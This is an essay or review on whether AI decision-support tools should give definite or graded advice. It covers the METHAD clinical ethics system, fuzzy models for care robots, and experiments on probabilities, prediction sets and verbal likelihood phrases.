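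The facts come from the form, where the clinician enters the size and likelihood of each expected gain or harm. A slider records whether the patient would prefer a longer life or a better one. The form has four levels for capacity to consent, while hospitals usually allow only two. If the patient's capacity is impaired, the form also covers any written instructions and how well they fit the present situation, then how well a relative or other representative knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows the wishes, the score is supposed to depend on benefit and harm alone.

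METHAD could therefore use a little of what the man with pneumonia told the night nurse. The doctor could rate him as marginally capable and record that he seems not to want the ventilator. The score would then reflect a preference, but not that he voiced it at night, frightened and short of breath, while pulling off a mask. The doctor would still have to judge how much those circumstances matter.

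Once the facts are in, the program updates the nodes in rounds. In each round, a node's new value depends on the values of the nodes that feed into it, each multiplied by the weight of its arrow. An S-shaped function then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The rounds continue until the values settle, and the value of the output node is the advice. Mkhitaryan, Giabbanelli and colleagues (2021), in *FCMpy*, a software package for such maps, give a standard version of the rule:

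- new value of node i = f(sum over all nodes j of: weight from j to i × current value of j)
- f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λx)), where λ sets how steep the S is

A made-up map with four nodes illustrates the rule. A competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment. Medical benefit is fixed at 0.9 and capacity to refuse at 1. The capacity node feeds a third node, "respect the refusal", with weight 0.7. The output node, "treat", receives benefit with weight 0.8 and "respect the refusal" with weight −1. "Respect the refusal" and "treat" both start at 0, and λ is 5.

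- *Round 1:* "respect the refusal" becomes f(0.7 × 1) = 0.97. "Treat" becomes f(0.8 × 0.9 − 1 × 0) = f(0.72) = 0.97, because the refusal has not reached it yet.
- *Round 2:* "treat" becomes f(0.72 − 0.97) = f(−0.25) = 0.22. Further rounds change nothing.

The advice is 0.22, which is fairly clearly against treatment. METHAD's own plots for such a case have the same shape. The score rises sharply at first because of the medical benefit, then falls once the refusal takes effect.

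The facts about the patient have to stay fixed, or re-enter the calculation in every round, because a map that used them only as starting values could give every patient the same score. *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2023) explains that a map with only one state in which it can settle ends up there whatever its starting values.

### Training on 69 cases

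Meier and colleagues set the weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, rather than by hand. The algorithm starts with many random sets of weights and checks how closely each reproduces the right answers. It then combines the best sets into new ones, makes occasional random changes, and repeats the process until the results stop improving.

The "right answers" were verdicts on 69 cases from published collections of clinical ethics cases. Where a collection gave no verdict, the team's ethicists supplied the one they thought a hospital ethics committee would most probably reach. The team also added copies of the cases with a single value changed, so that training could isolate the effect of each factor. The trained system therefore models what committees tend to say, and Meier and colleagues acknowledge that even committee decisions are not morally objective.

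To test the model, they trained it on two thirds of the cases and compared its scores with the verdicts on the remaining third. They did this for three different splits, training ten models on each. With scores of 0.5 or more counted as approval, METHAD agreed with the ethicists on 75% of the test cases, against 92% of the cases it had trained on. On average, its scores were 0.23 away from the ethicists' verdicts on the test cases and 0.11 away on the training cases. The test results varied a good deal by type of case:

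| Type of case | Cases | Agreement | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% | 0.18 |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% | 0.17 |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% | 0.22 |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% | 0.23 |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% | 0.25 |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% | 0.32 |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% | 0.30 |

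A third of the dataset is 23 cases, so a test set had about one mental health case, and we can conclude very little from the 27%. The overall figure of 75% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If the ethicists had approved treatment in 60% of the cases, for example, a program that always printed "treat" would have agreed with them 60% of the time.

For a graded output, the mean error matters more than the rate of agreement, because the user sees the number itself. Meier and colleagues point out that the two measures can conflict. A score of 0.45 counts as a mistake if the ethicists' verdict is 0.6, even though the two are close, while a score of 0.55 counts as correct if the verdict is 1.0. A clinician who saw that 0.55 would think the case was finely balanced, when the ethicists had no doubts about it.

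### Whether a middle score marks a borderline case

METHAD's score can flag borderline cases, as Meier and colleagues intended, only if most cases that score near 0.5 really are borderline.

METHAD's early scores were wrong even in some clear cases. Most ethicists think that doctors must respect a competent patient's refusal of highly beneficial treatment, such as a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion, even if the patient will die. But METHAD's early scores for treating such patients against their will were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In most training cases, a treatment with large benefits and few side effects was also one to recommend, and the training gave too little weight to the exceptions.

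The four-node map can reproduce this mistake. Suppose training had set the weight from "respect the refusal" to "treat" at −0.7 when it should have been −1. The final score would be f(0.72 − 0.68) = f(0.04) = 0.55. A doctor would see a near tie and might give the case more thought, but she would be weighing the patient's refusal against the medical benefit, which she should not do here.

Meier and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training cases in which autonomy is decisive, and refusals now have the highest agreement of any type. They could do this because they already knew the right answer. With an unfamiliar dilemma, nobody could tell from a score of 0.55 whether the moral question was close or one of the weights was wrong.

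The average error of 0.23 is large enough to make a middling score an unreliable sign of a close case. If a hospital asked for extra scrutiny of all scores between 0.4 and 0.6, an error of just over 0.1 would move a case from the exact middle out of that band. Clear cases could enter the band just as easily. Doctors should still look harder at those cases, since a mistaken model is as good a reason for scrutiny as a close question. But the band would miss other mistakes. A refusal that ethicists would put at 0.1 could, with an error of 0.6, come out at 0.7, and a doctor who relied on the band would take that as a reasonably clear case for treatment.

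A middle score has a further ambiguity. In the standard rule, a total input of zero gives exactly 0.5. The total can be zero because strong reasons on the two sides cancel out, or because there are hardly any reasons on either side. A patient whose treatment could save his life but who may not want it would get about the same score as a patient for whom the treatment makes no difference. The doctor should think hard about the former and need not think long about the latter. (METHAD's S-shaped function may have a different centre, in which case the ambiguous score would be some other number.)

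The steepness of the S also affects how many cases look borderline. For the same patient and the same reasons, the input of −0.25 in the worked example gives a score of 0.44 if λ is 1, 0.22 if it is 5 and 0.01 if it is 20. Mkhitaryan and colleagues mention a related weakness of maps that experts build by hand, which may produce only extreme values such as 0 or 1. Training on graded verdicts limits this problem, because a curve with the wrong steepness would fit them badly. Still, 0.44 and 0.22 would suggest quite different things to a doctor, and she cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the curve.

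The more serious problem for the context claim is that missing facts do not push the score towards the middle, because a middle score reflects only the balance among the facts the program has. Meier and colleagues give an example. If the form had no field for loss of quality of life, training would lead METHAD to recommend any treatment that the patient agreed to and that prolonged life by enough. A patient who could gain a year only in excruciating pain would then get a high score, something like 0.9, just when the doctor most needed to add what the form had left out.

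METHAD deliberately leaves out justice. Meier and colleagues found no agreed theory of fair distribution to build in, and health systems differ too much to share one. The British health service, for instance, seeks the greatest benefit for its budget, while the United States has traditionally left more to individual choice. METHAD therefore gives advice about the individual patient only, and the user has to decide whether a treatment costs too much. The man with pneumonia would get the same score whether he would take the last intensive care bed or one of ten free beds. The doctor therefore still has to weigh questions of fairness herself, as proponents of fuzzy outputs would wish. But she would also have to do so if the display showed "treat", and a decimal score doesn't remind her to.

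Researchers could test the claim about borderline cases without involving clinicians. They could ask several ethicists to judge each case separately, then check whether the ethicists disagree on the cases that score near 0.5. The published tests measure agreement with a single verdict per case, which cannot settle this question.

### The commentaries

METHAD attracted an unusual amount of comment for a prototype. The project's website, *METHAD* (Meier, Hein and colleagues), lists 26 individuals and groups who have written about the system. Some of their criticisms directly concern the form of its output.

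Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that the scale has no neutral midpoint, since a score of exactly 0.5 counts as approval. They see this as a bias towards intervention. This objection to the cut-off is not very convincing, because few scores will be exactly 0.5, and 0.49 counts as a rejection just as 0.51 counts as an approval. But they also suspect that the bias has a deeper source, because METHAD has separate principles for good and bad outcomes. Outcomes are therefore counted twice, which leaves less room for duties and fairness. The errors about competent refusals fit this suspicion, since all of them leaned towards treatment.

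In their own model, Coin and Dubljević score the person acting, the deed and the consequences separately, from −2 to +2, with 0 when there is no information about a component. Displaying these scores would let a doctor distinguish conflicting reasons, such as +2 for the consequences and −2 for the deed, from a lack of information, shown by a row of zeros. METHAD's single number can make these two situations look the same.

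They also note that many of METHAD's inputs are subjective, so two users could enter different values for the same patient and get different scores. Two doctors might disagree, for example, about how well a daughter knows her father's wishes. Reporting the score to two decimal places therefore makes it look more exact than it is. And because the score partly reflects the doctor's own judgement, she could later mistake her own estimate for independent support.

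Demaree-Cotton and colleagues think that displayed weights could help committees state their reasons, but they are more doubtful about METHAD's accuracy. They compare it with programs that detect lung cancer, which can outperform radiologists because their training data include later diagnoses, including cancers that radiologists missed in early scans. No later test shows that an ethics committee was wrong, so METHAD can at best match the committees it imitates. This would still be useful when there is no time to convene a committee.

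They add that the training cases are rather obvious. It is fairly clear that an unconscious adult should have difficult surgery that will very probably save his life. It is much less clear whether a child should go through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life, a question they connect with the British case of Charlie Gard. Trade-offs that are right in easy cases may not carry over to hard ones. This weakens the argument for a graded score, because the score is supposed to flag hard cases and METHAD's training data are least useful for those.

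Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, argue that developers cannot set justice aside, because patients already have unequal access to critical care and vaccines. They also warn that people may rely too much on such systems, and mention anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first evidence received, however weak. A decimal may anchor people as strongly as a word does. A doctor who would have found a case clear on her own could begin to doubt her judgement if she saw 0.55 first.

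Rahimzadeh and colleagues work on software that helps committees decide who may use genetic data for research. They value it because every applicant goes through the same review on the same standard inputs. This is an advantage, but it is in some tension with the case for fuzzy outputs, because equal treatment depends on everyone using the same short list of facts. If users bring in further facts, as proponents of fuzzy outputs want, similar cases may get different decisions depending on who handles them.

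In a commentary printed with theirs, Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou put the objection more bluntly. They call METHAD a classic example of "technical sweetness", meaning that its makers solved an attractive technical problem without first asking whether anyone needed the solution.

In their reply, *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022), Meier and colleagues separated criticisms of how they had developed METHAD from the general question of whether hospitals should use such systems. On the general question, Meier conceded in 2026 that clinical use would require much higher agreement than 75%, and that real decisions are best left to people for now.

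### A definite score or a list of arguments

Meier prefers METHAD's definite advice to chatbots' lists of arguments. His main evidence is a test that Rahimzadeh and another group of colleagues published in 2023. They gave ChatGPT the case of a woman in labour at 36 weeks who refuses a caesarean section. Her obstetrician thinks she needs one because of a complication that could endanger her and the baby. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles but did not recommend an action. It concluded that the decision should consider the best interests of both woman and baby and weigh these against the other principles.

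Like the answers that proponents of fuzzy outputs ask for, this one names the relevant considerations and leaves the decision to the doctor. According to Meier, however, it got some of these considerations wrong. It repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically indicated. It also implied that overriding her refusal for her own sake alone would be ethically equivalent to overriding it to protect the baby as well. Meier holds that the dilemma depends entirely on this difference, because only a danger to someone else could outweigh a competent refusal.

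A doctor who took the list as a fair survey of the issues would have started from a false picture. The absence of a verdict would not have protected her, and it might have made her less careful, since people have less reason to check an answer that does not tell them to do anything. METHAD had gone wrong on the same kind of case, but its output was a number, so ethicists could compare it with their own verdict and correct the fault. An error in a balanced-looking paragraph is harder to find, because someone who knows the ethics has to read the text closely.

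Meier gives two further reasons for preferring METHAD to a chatbot. First, its nodes have fixed meanings, so ethicists can inspect the weights and see whether autonomy, for example, counts enough. Second, a chatbot's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. Both reasons concern how well people can trace the advice to its source, and a yes-or-no version of METHAD would have the same advantages.

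The evidence about chatbots is thin and old, consisting of one case put to a 2023 model, and Meier cautions that later models may not share its faults. He explains that chatbots often avoid verdicts because their makers' content policies discourage definite ethical advice, though the chatbots could technically give it. The companies therefore choose this open form and could change it without altering the underlying model.

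Meier's praise for definite advice is also hard to reconcile with the 2022 argument that the score reveals doubtful cases. Both can be true, but not of the same score. His examples of definite advice are 0.13 and 0.97, whereas 0.55 is definite only if someone applies the cut-off. METHAD is therefore close to a crisp adviser when it scores a case near 0 or 1, and close to an open one otherwise. The argument that openness makes people think applies only to the cases with less definite scores.

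### Fuzzy models for care robots

More recent work applies fuzzy logic to machines that act. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, present a model called fEDM, for fuzzy ethical decision making. In their example, taken from Anderson and colleagues, a care robot brings a competent adult her medicine and she refuses it. The robot can accept her decision, try again later or try again now.

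The model takes two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe the patient's illness is and one for how good her mental condition is. It converts them into degrees of membership in vague categories such as "high severity", and applies rules to these. One rule is that high severity and a bad mental condition mean a high risk of physical harm. Each rule has a certainty factor for how strongly the experts believe it, and for this rule it is 0.9. If the patient's illness is severe to degree 0.9 and her mental condition is bad to degree 0.8, the model multiplies the smaller degree by the certainty factor, giving 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for high risk. Further rules link low risk to accepting the refusal, medium risk to trying later and high risk to trying now.

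Although fEDM uses degrees throughout its reasoning, it ends in one definite action, as a robot at the bedside almost has to. Nobody receives the degrees as advice, so the question of whether they make a user more thoughtful does not apply.

To check their rules, Dyoub and Lisi translated them into a kind of network that reveals gaps, contradictions, loops and duplicates, and found none. They then compared the model with a reference version they had discussed with experts, and found that the rules ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. For a patient with a moderately severe illness and a good mental condition, the original rules would lead the robot to accept the refusal. When moderate long-term consequences are included, the reference version has the robot try again later. The omission changed the robot's action but could not be seen in the model's output, and it was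 found because people who knew the field had written down which factors mattered.

Even after the repair, the model failed one of its two numerical tests. Its degree of support for "try again later" was 0.64, but the experts had set the standard at more than 0.70. At that stage, Dyoub and Lisi had programmed the part that estimates risk and were still working on the whole system.

*fEDM+* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2026) describes their next version, which also recommends a single action but adds a score for each ethical principle and a written explanation. The designers label every rule with the principles they think it serves. When a rule applies, the score for each of those principles increases by the degree to which the rule applies, multiplied by the rule's certainty factor. For example, a rule labelled with beneficence and non-maleficence that applies to degree 0.8, with a certainty factor of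 0.9, adds 0.72 to both scores.

The scores give a user more to argue with than a recommended action alone, much as Demaree-Cotton and colleagues hoped METHAD's weights would. But the scores depend on how the designers label each rule. If they changed a rule's label from beneficence to autonomy, the explanation would change but the recommended action would not. A nurse who read that autonomy was the main reason would be learning how the designers had classified their rules.

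In *fEDM+*, Dyoub and Lisi also test the model against several stakeholder viewpoints rather than a single correct answer. Each viewpoint, such as that of a user group or a policy authority, has its own order of principles and tolerance for risk. The model passes if, in every case, its decision is close enough to what at least one stakeholder would accept. This sensibly avoids counting a defensible decision as an error, but it also allows the model to pass when every other stakeholder objects. A person at the bedside would benefit from knowing about such a split, and displaying it would resemble Wang's proposal to flag a choice as hard when defensible weightings give different results. However, *fEDM+* uses the viewpoints to validate the model, and the outputs it lists are the action, the scores and the explanation.

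*ff4ERA* (2025), a framework for ethical risk assessment, produces a separate risk score for each type of harm, such as physical injury, loss of autonomy or loss of trust, and does not recommend an action. Each score combines the estimated level of risk, the experts' confidence in it and the importance they attach to that type of harm. If a patient refuses medicine, for example, the framework could give high scores both to the physical harm from the missed dose and to the violation of her autonomy from insisting that she take it. The two scores would show a person the conflict and leave the choice open, which a single number like METHAD's cannot do.

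When *ff4ERA* tested its framework by varying all the inputs together, the importance weights and confidence values that experts had set in advance had the dominant influence on the scores. The scores look like measurements of the patient's situation, but priorities that someone fixed beforehand make up a large part of them. A user who did not examine those priorities would be deciding less than the open format suggests. The framework is also meant to support designers and regulators, not only doctors on duty, and its scores are supposed to feed into the choices of artificial agents.

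### What is missing without users

Meier and colleagues tested METHAD on written cases and compared its scores with ethicists' verdicts. Dyoub and Lisi tested their rules against formal criteria and a reference model, and *ff4ERA* used a case study and a sensitivity analysis. Such tests can show that a program is consistent or that it agrees with experts. But none of them involved anyone who had to act on the advice, so they provide no evidence for or against the context claim or the responsibility claim. Even perfect agreement with ethicists would not show whether doctors respond to a score of 0.55 by going back to the patient or by rounding it up to "treat".

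*A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (Hein, Meier and colleagues, 2022) suggests using METHAD for informal guidance and education. These modest uses would make a first trial easier to run. Researchers could start by comparing the score with a plain yes or no among medical students. A benefit for students would not guarantee one for a tired doctor at night, but if the score didn't help in a classroom, with time to think and no patient waiting, there would be reason to doubt that it would help on a ward.

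Any such trial would have to account for the effects of the form as well as the output. Before METHAD produces a score, the clinician has to consider whether the patient would rather have a longer life or a better one, how well any written instructions fit the case, and how much the family really knows. Meier and colleagues encourage staff to fill in the form with the patient where they can. A doctor who does so may learn more about the patient than any output could prompt her to find out. Or, after twenty questions, she may feel that she has covered everything that matters and pay less attention to the nurse's note. To separate these effects from that of the score, some participants would have to complete the form and receive no advice.

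## Experiments that compare crisp advice with uncertain advice

Nobody has yet tested METHAD's score with clinicians in a controlled trial, but researchers have tested simpler tools with people who had to act on the output. Typically, some participants see a plain answer or no answer, while others see a probability, a set of possible answers or a hedged phrase. The studies usually measure accuracy, time and how often people follow the advice, so they provide some evidence on the context claim but almost none on responsibility.

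How often people follow advice is, by itself, a poor measure of how well they use it. Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two doctors each override it 20 times. The first overrides at random, so she corrects about 4 errors, reverses about 16 right answers and ends with about 68 right. The second chooses her cases better, so she corrects 12 errors, reverses 8 right answers and ends with 84 right. A display that makes people override more often could therefore make their decisions better or worse.

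### A yes or no against a probability

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Calibrated Coarsening*. They asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or deny simplified versions of real loan applications, and paid a small bonus for each correct decision. One group had no AI help. A second saw an AI's score for each applicant as a probability. Three more groups saw only whether that score was above a cut-off, which was 30%, 50% or 70% depending on the group. The 50% version is in effect a crisp recommendation, because someone relying on the AI alone should approve every applicant above that cut-off and deny the rest.

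The group with the 50% cut-off was 4 percentage points more accurate than the group that saw the probability, and 6 points more accurate than the group without help. It also decided about 7% faster than the probability group. The other two cut-offs did worse, so a yes-or-no signal needs the right cut-off to be useful. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let participants choose, over half preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI to the full probability.

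Blackwell's theorem implies that an ideal reasoner could not have gained from the coarser signal, but people who give the AI too little weight can. A specialist with a bad feeling about an applicant who scores 55% may well deny the loan. If he sees only that the score is above 50%, he can't tell this applicant from the others above 50%, many of whom score much higher, so he is more likely to approve.

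In the pneumonia example, the doctor did not act on the daughter's remark because the crisp answer hid how close the case was. Hiding how close a case was helped the loan specialists because their own impressions did not predict who would repay among applicants with the same AI score. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a crisp answer can beat a graded one when the AI already has all the relevant information, but it doesn't show what happens when the user knows something more.

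Other research on confidence scores has mixed results. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews a 2020 experiment in which seeing the model's confidence helped people trust it more appropriately but did not by itself improve the decisions they made with it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites medical research from 2020 by Tschandl and colleagues in which confidence scores improved diagnostic accuracy. In the paper's own question-answering experiment, the AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but explanations that cited specific evidence from the question raised appropriate switching by 12%.

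*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that when breast cancer software showed low confidence scores, users trusted it less, agreed with it less, and took longer to make a diagnosis. The paper links this caution to more thoughtful decision-making. That may be right, but users would also have been slower and agreed less if they had merely become reluctant to follow the software.

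### When people know something the model does not

An experiment can show whether people use information that the model lacks only if its participants have such information. Few experiments meet this condition, and none of the five discussed here compares a yes-or-no answer with a graded one. They show how well people combine advice with their own knowledge, but not whether graded answers help them do so, which the context claim also requires.

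Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, had 664 people predict the sale prices of houses. Participants saw the model's predicted price and a list of features, some of which the model had not used. They practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each prediction, and then priced 12 more without feedback. Some participants also got prompts about the features unavailable to the model.

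Even without the prompts, people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone, so a definite price with no degree attached did not stop them from adding something useful. The prompts made people more likely to blend the model's figure with their own judgement, but did not make them more accurate. Among participants with little experience of browsing houses, learning during practice that the model had blind spots made predictions worse, unless they were also reminded at each house which features those were.

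*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* offers a possible reason why people struggle with this. Participants in its experiment predicted demand for 20 products. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weights whether or not they knew anything valuable. For example, suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100, and a shop manager knows that a street festival will bring in 40 more customers. Her own prediction is 140, but she averages the two and orders 120. The next week the algorithm predicts 100 again. She knows nothing special but has a hunch of 80, so she orders 90 when she should have ordered 100. She follows the algorithm too closely in the first week and not closely enough in the second. In the experiment, this habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

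Showing people which features the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, and a later intervention that encouraged them to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information cut it by 34%. Neither remedy relied on making the algorithm's answer less definite. Listing the features a tool used may do more to bring context into a decision than expressing its answer as a decimal. But Holstein and colleagues' prompts had a similar purpose and did not improve accuracy, so a list will not necessarily help.

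*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the case of the man with pneumonia. The researchers gave chest X-rays to 227 professional radiologists. They varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities for various conditions, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the scan, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI's probabilities were based only on the X-ray. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each answer with the combined assessment of five experienced chest radiologists.

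Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. Seeing the AI's probabilities did not, on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and they moved their own estimates towards its probabilities. Diagnoses got better when the AI's score was close to 0 or 1 and worse when it was uncertain. This is a serious problem for the idea that a middling score makes an expert look more carefully and so decide better.

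Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to a form of the double-counting described earlier. The radiologists treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both were based largely on the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the chance to 40%. The shadow multiplies the odds by six, from 0.11 to 0.67. A radiologist who has noticed the shadow then sees that the AI, relying on the same shadow, also puts the chance at 40%. If she counts this as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by six again, reaches 4 and believes the chance is 80%. The radiologists in the study also gave the AI's figures too little weight, which would have reduced the error but not eliminated it.

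Participants in that experiment saw either a probability or nothing, so it can't show whether a plain "condition present" would have done more or less harm. Uncertain scores were not harmful in every experiment. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) showed 1,501 people a calibrated probability that each of 30 statements was true. The probabilities came from GPT-4o without internet access, while the participants could look things up.

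Overall, participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). Their own judgment helped when the AI's figure was 50%, where they were right 62% of the time. But when the figure was below about 33% or above about 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI, mainly because they were overconfident in their own knowledge. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29% were true.

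They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely. This is the best evidence that a graded score can direct people's attention, and here it mostly did so well. But the score only helps people account for context if it is middling when the model lacks a crucial fact. A missing fact can just as well leave the score close to 1, as it could with METHAD.

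In a second stage, the same researchers replaced the exact probabilities with three levels: 24% ("likely false"), 57% ("uncertain") and 81% ("likely true"). People were about as accurate as with the exact figures, and more accurate than without AI. A rough grade may therefore be enough, at least for this task. People's contribution to accuracy is also shrinking. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best division of labour between people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every statement to the AI.

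The last of the five experiments controlled exactly what people knew. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) used an online card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red, and could change their guess. They played 24 rounds, and 703 people took part in the study.

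Three of the groups received perfectly calibrated probabilities from the AI and differed only in which cards they could see. The first group saw a fair sample. The researchers rigged the second group's sample to exaggerate whatever the AI had missed, so if the pile was redder than the AI's probability implied, the visible cards were even redder than the pile. They rigged the third group's sample the opposite way, so the visible cards tended to hide what the AI had missed. Among participants who had started with the worse colour, those in the first two groups switched to the better one more often than those in the third, by at least 15 percentage points.

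Even a perfectly calibrated score helps people much less if their private information misleads them where the AI is wrong. Adjusting the AI's figures to fit how confident participants tended to be improved their choices, but only by about 2 points. In a hospital, a nurse's well-founded worry would be like the helpful sample of cards, and a doctor's prejudice would be like the misleading one. The tool's makers could not easily tell which one a doctor was relying on.

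### Prediction sets

A prediction set leaves the choice open in a more literal way, by listing several answers. The standard way to build one is conformal prediction, which works with any model that assigns a probability to each possible answer. The makers of a diagnostic tool could do it as follows, with made-up numbers and a target of 80%:

1. They take nine past patients whose diagnoses are certain and whom they did not use to train the model. For each patient, they compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. In order, the results are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90.
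2. They multiply the number of patients plus one by the target rate, 10 × 0.8 = 8, and take the eighth value, which is 0.75. (If the product is not a whole number, they round up.)
3. For a new patient, they list every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is below 0.75. This means every diagnosis with a probability above 0.25.

If the model gives a new patient a 0.90 chance of pneumonia, 0.07 of heart failure and 0.03 of a blood clot in the lung, the set contains only pneumonia. If the figures are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. The doctor can therefore tell from the size of the set how uncertain the model is.

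For new patients like the original nine, such sets will contain the right diagnosis at least 80% of the time on average. But that average is taken over all the groups of nine patients the makers might have picked, as well as over new patients. With so few patients in the group, there is about a 7% chance that the sets will contain the right diagnosis less than 60% of the time. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the usual statement of the guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on calibration samples that are too small.

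The best use of a prediction set is also not well defined, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. A doctor who sees "pneumonia or heart failure" doesn't know that the model assigns pneumonia a probability of 0.45 and heart failure 0.35, so she has no odds to adjust when the patient's daughter mentions his swollen ankles.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues describe a randomised trial they ran with 450 participants and three tasks: recognising objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. Participants received no help, a list of the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set, which varied in size but included the right answer as often as the list did. On all three tasks, people were more accurate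 with the conformal sets than with the fixed lists or without help.

On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. When the researchers built the sets less efficiently, so that they contained 2.77 answers on average instead of 2.49, accuracy was 56.9%. The trial had no group that saw a single answer, but the model's first choice on this task was right 67.2% of the time. Someone who always accepted that choice would have been more accurate than the average participant with a set. The same was true on the task with names, but not on the one with photographs.

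Participants in the trial knew how often the conformal sets contained the right answer, and their choices reflected it. On the emotion task, the stated rate was 92%, and participants picked an answer from the set 92% of the time. Departing from the set in 8% of cases is sensible, but a person could do so in cases where the set contained the right answer.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, did include a single-answer group, although its members also saw the model's score for that answer. Each of 600 participants labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. The researchers had distorted 12 of the images with effects such as blur, snow or frost, which made the model much less reliable. Estimated accuracy depended heavily on the kind of image:

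| Images | One answer with score | Ten answers with scores | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted, easy | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Undistorted, hard, smaller sets | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, hard, smaller sets | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, larger sets | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The third row is the strongest result in favour of an open answer. People without any advice got 23.6% of those images right. A single answer made them less accurate, a clear case of over-reliance, while a set nearly doubled their accuracy. In the last row, where the sets contained about 91 labels on average, people without advice scored 52.2%. The sets didn't reduce accuracy as the other two displays did, but they didn't improve it either.

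Larger sets also lowered accuracy on hard undistorted images, from 74.2% to 52.8%, perhaps because reading through so many labels is tiring. When people with sets mislabelled an undistorted image, the right label had been on their screen 60% of the time. On easy images, the single answer was usually right and the other labels were mostly a distraction.

This makes it hard to recommend one display for every case. A hospital would want single answers where its model is reliable and short sets of answers where it is not, but it may not find out that the model has become unreliable until afterwards. Participants also saw the same images as the model, so the experiment tests whether people can tell good suggestions from bad ones, not whether they bring in facts the model didn't have.

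Zhang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which people who could choose only from the prediction set tended to be more accurate than people who could choose any label, provided the model was well calibrated. This result favors restricting people's choices, but the restriction would stop a doctor from acting on a diagnosis that she had reason to suspect and the model had left out of the set.

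### How people read "likely"

Many tools could express their uncertainty in words instead, but people disagree about what the words mean. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) recounts an early survey in which Kent asked 23 intelligence officers to put numbers on expressions common in their reports, and got a range of answers. It also describes a study by Doupnik and Richter, who found that German accountants took the probability expressions in international accounting standards to mean significantly lower chances than American accountants did.

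*Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) found that people agreed on the meaning of extreme words such as "always" and "impossible" but not on the words in between, and that statisticians' interpretations varied as widely as everyone else's. It concluded that a table translating the phrases into numbers was infeasible, partly because their meaning changes with context. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a review of half a century of research, did identify five expressions, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", that people interpret similarly enough for use in standard scales, but "leaning towards treatment" is not among them.

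Averages make probability words look more precise than they are. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools several studies and reports averages of 85% for "very likely", 72% for "quite likely" and 59% for "somewhat likely". But in one of those studies, by Beyth-Marom, the middle half of readers' estimates for "likely" ranged from 55% to 85%.

Differences of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose the tool in the pneumonia case prints "likely to benefit", and two doctors then learn that the man spent the previous month in bed. Both give this fact the same weight, dividing the odds of benefit by three. The doctor who reads "likely" as 55% ends up at 29% and withholds the ventilator. The doctor who reads it as 85% ends up at 65% and ventilates.

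Printing "likely (55%)" would remove this disagreement, and numbers also make it easier to compare one patient's chances with another's, but they do not make the uncertainty clear to everyone. *Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions* (2024) tested forecasts that came with an interval, a range likely to contain the true value. Some participants were unsure what kind of interval it was, and some needed more statistical information to connect it with the word "likelihood". Participants also wanted to know how accurate the model had been in the past, which a doctor might reasonably ask about a 55% estimate too.

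### Hedged answers from language models

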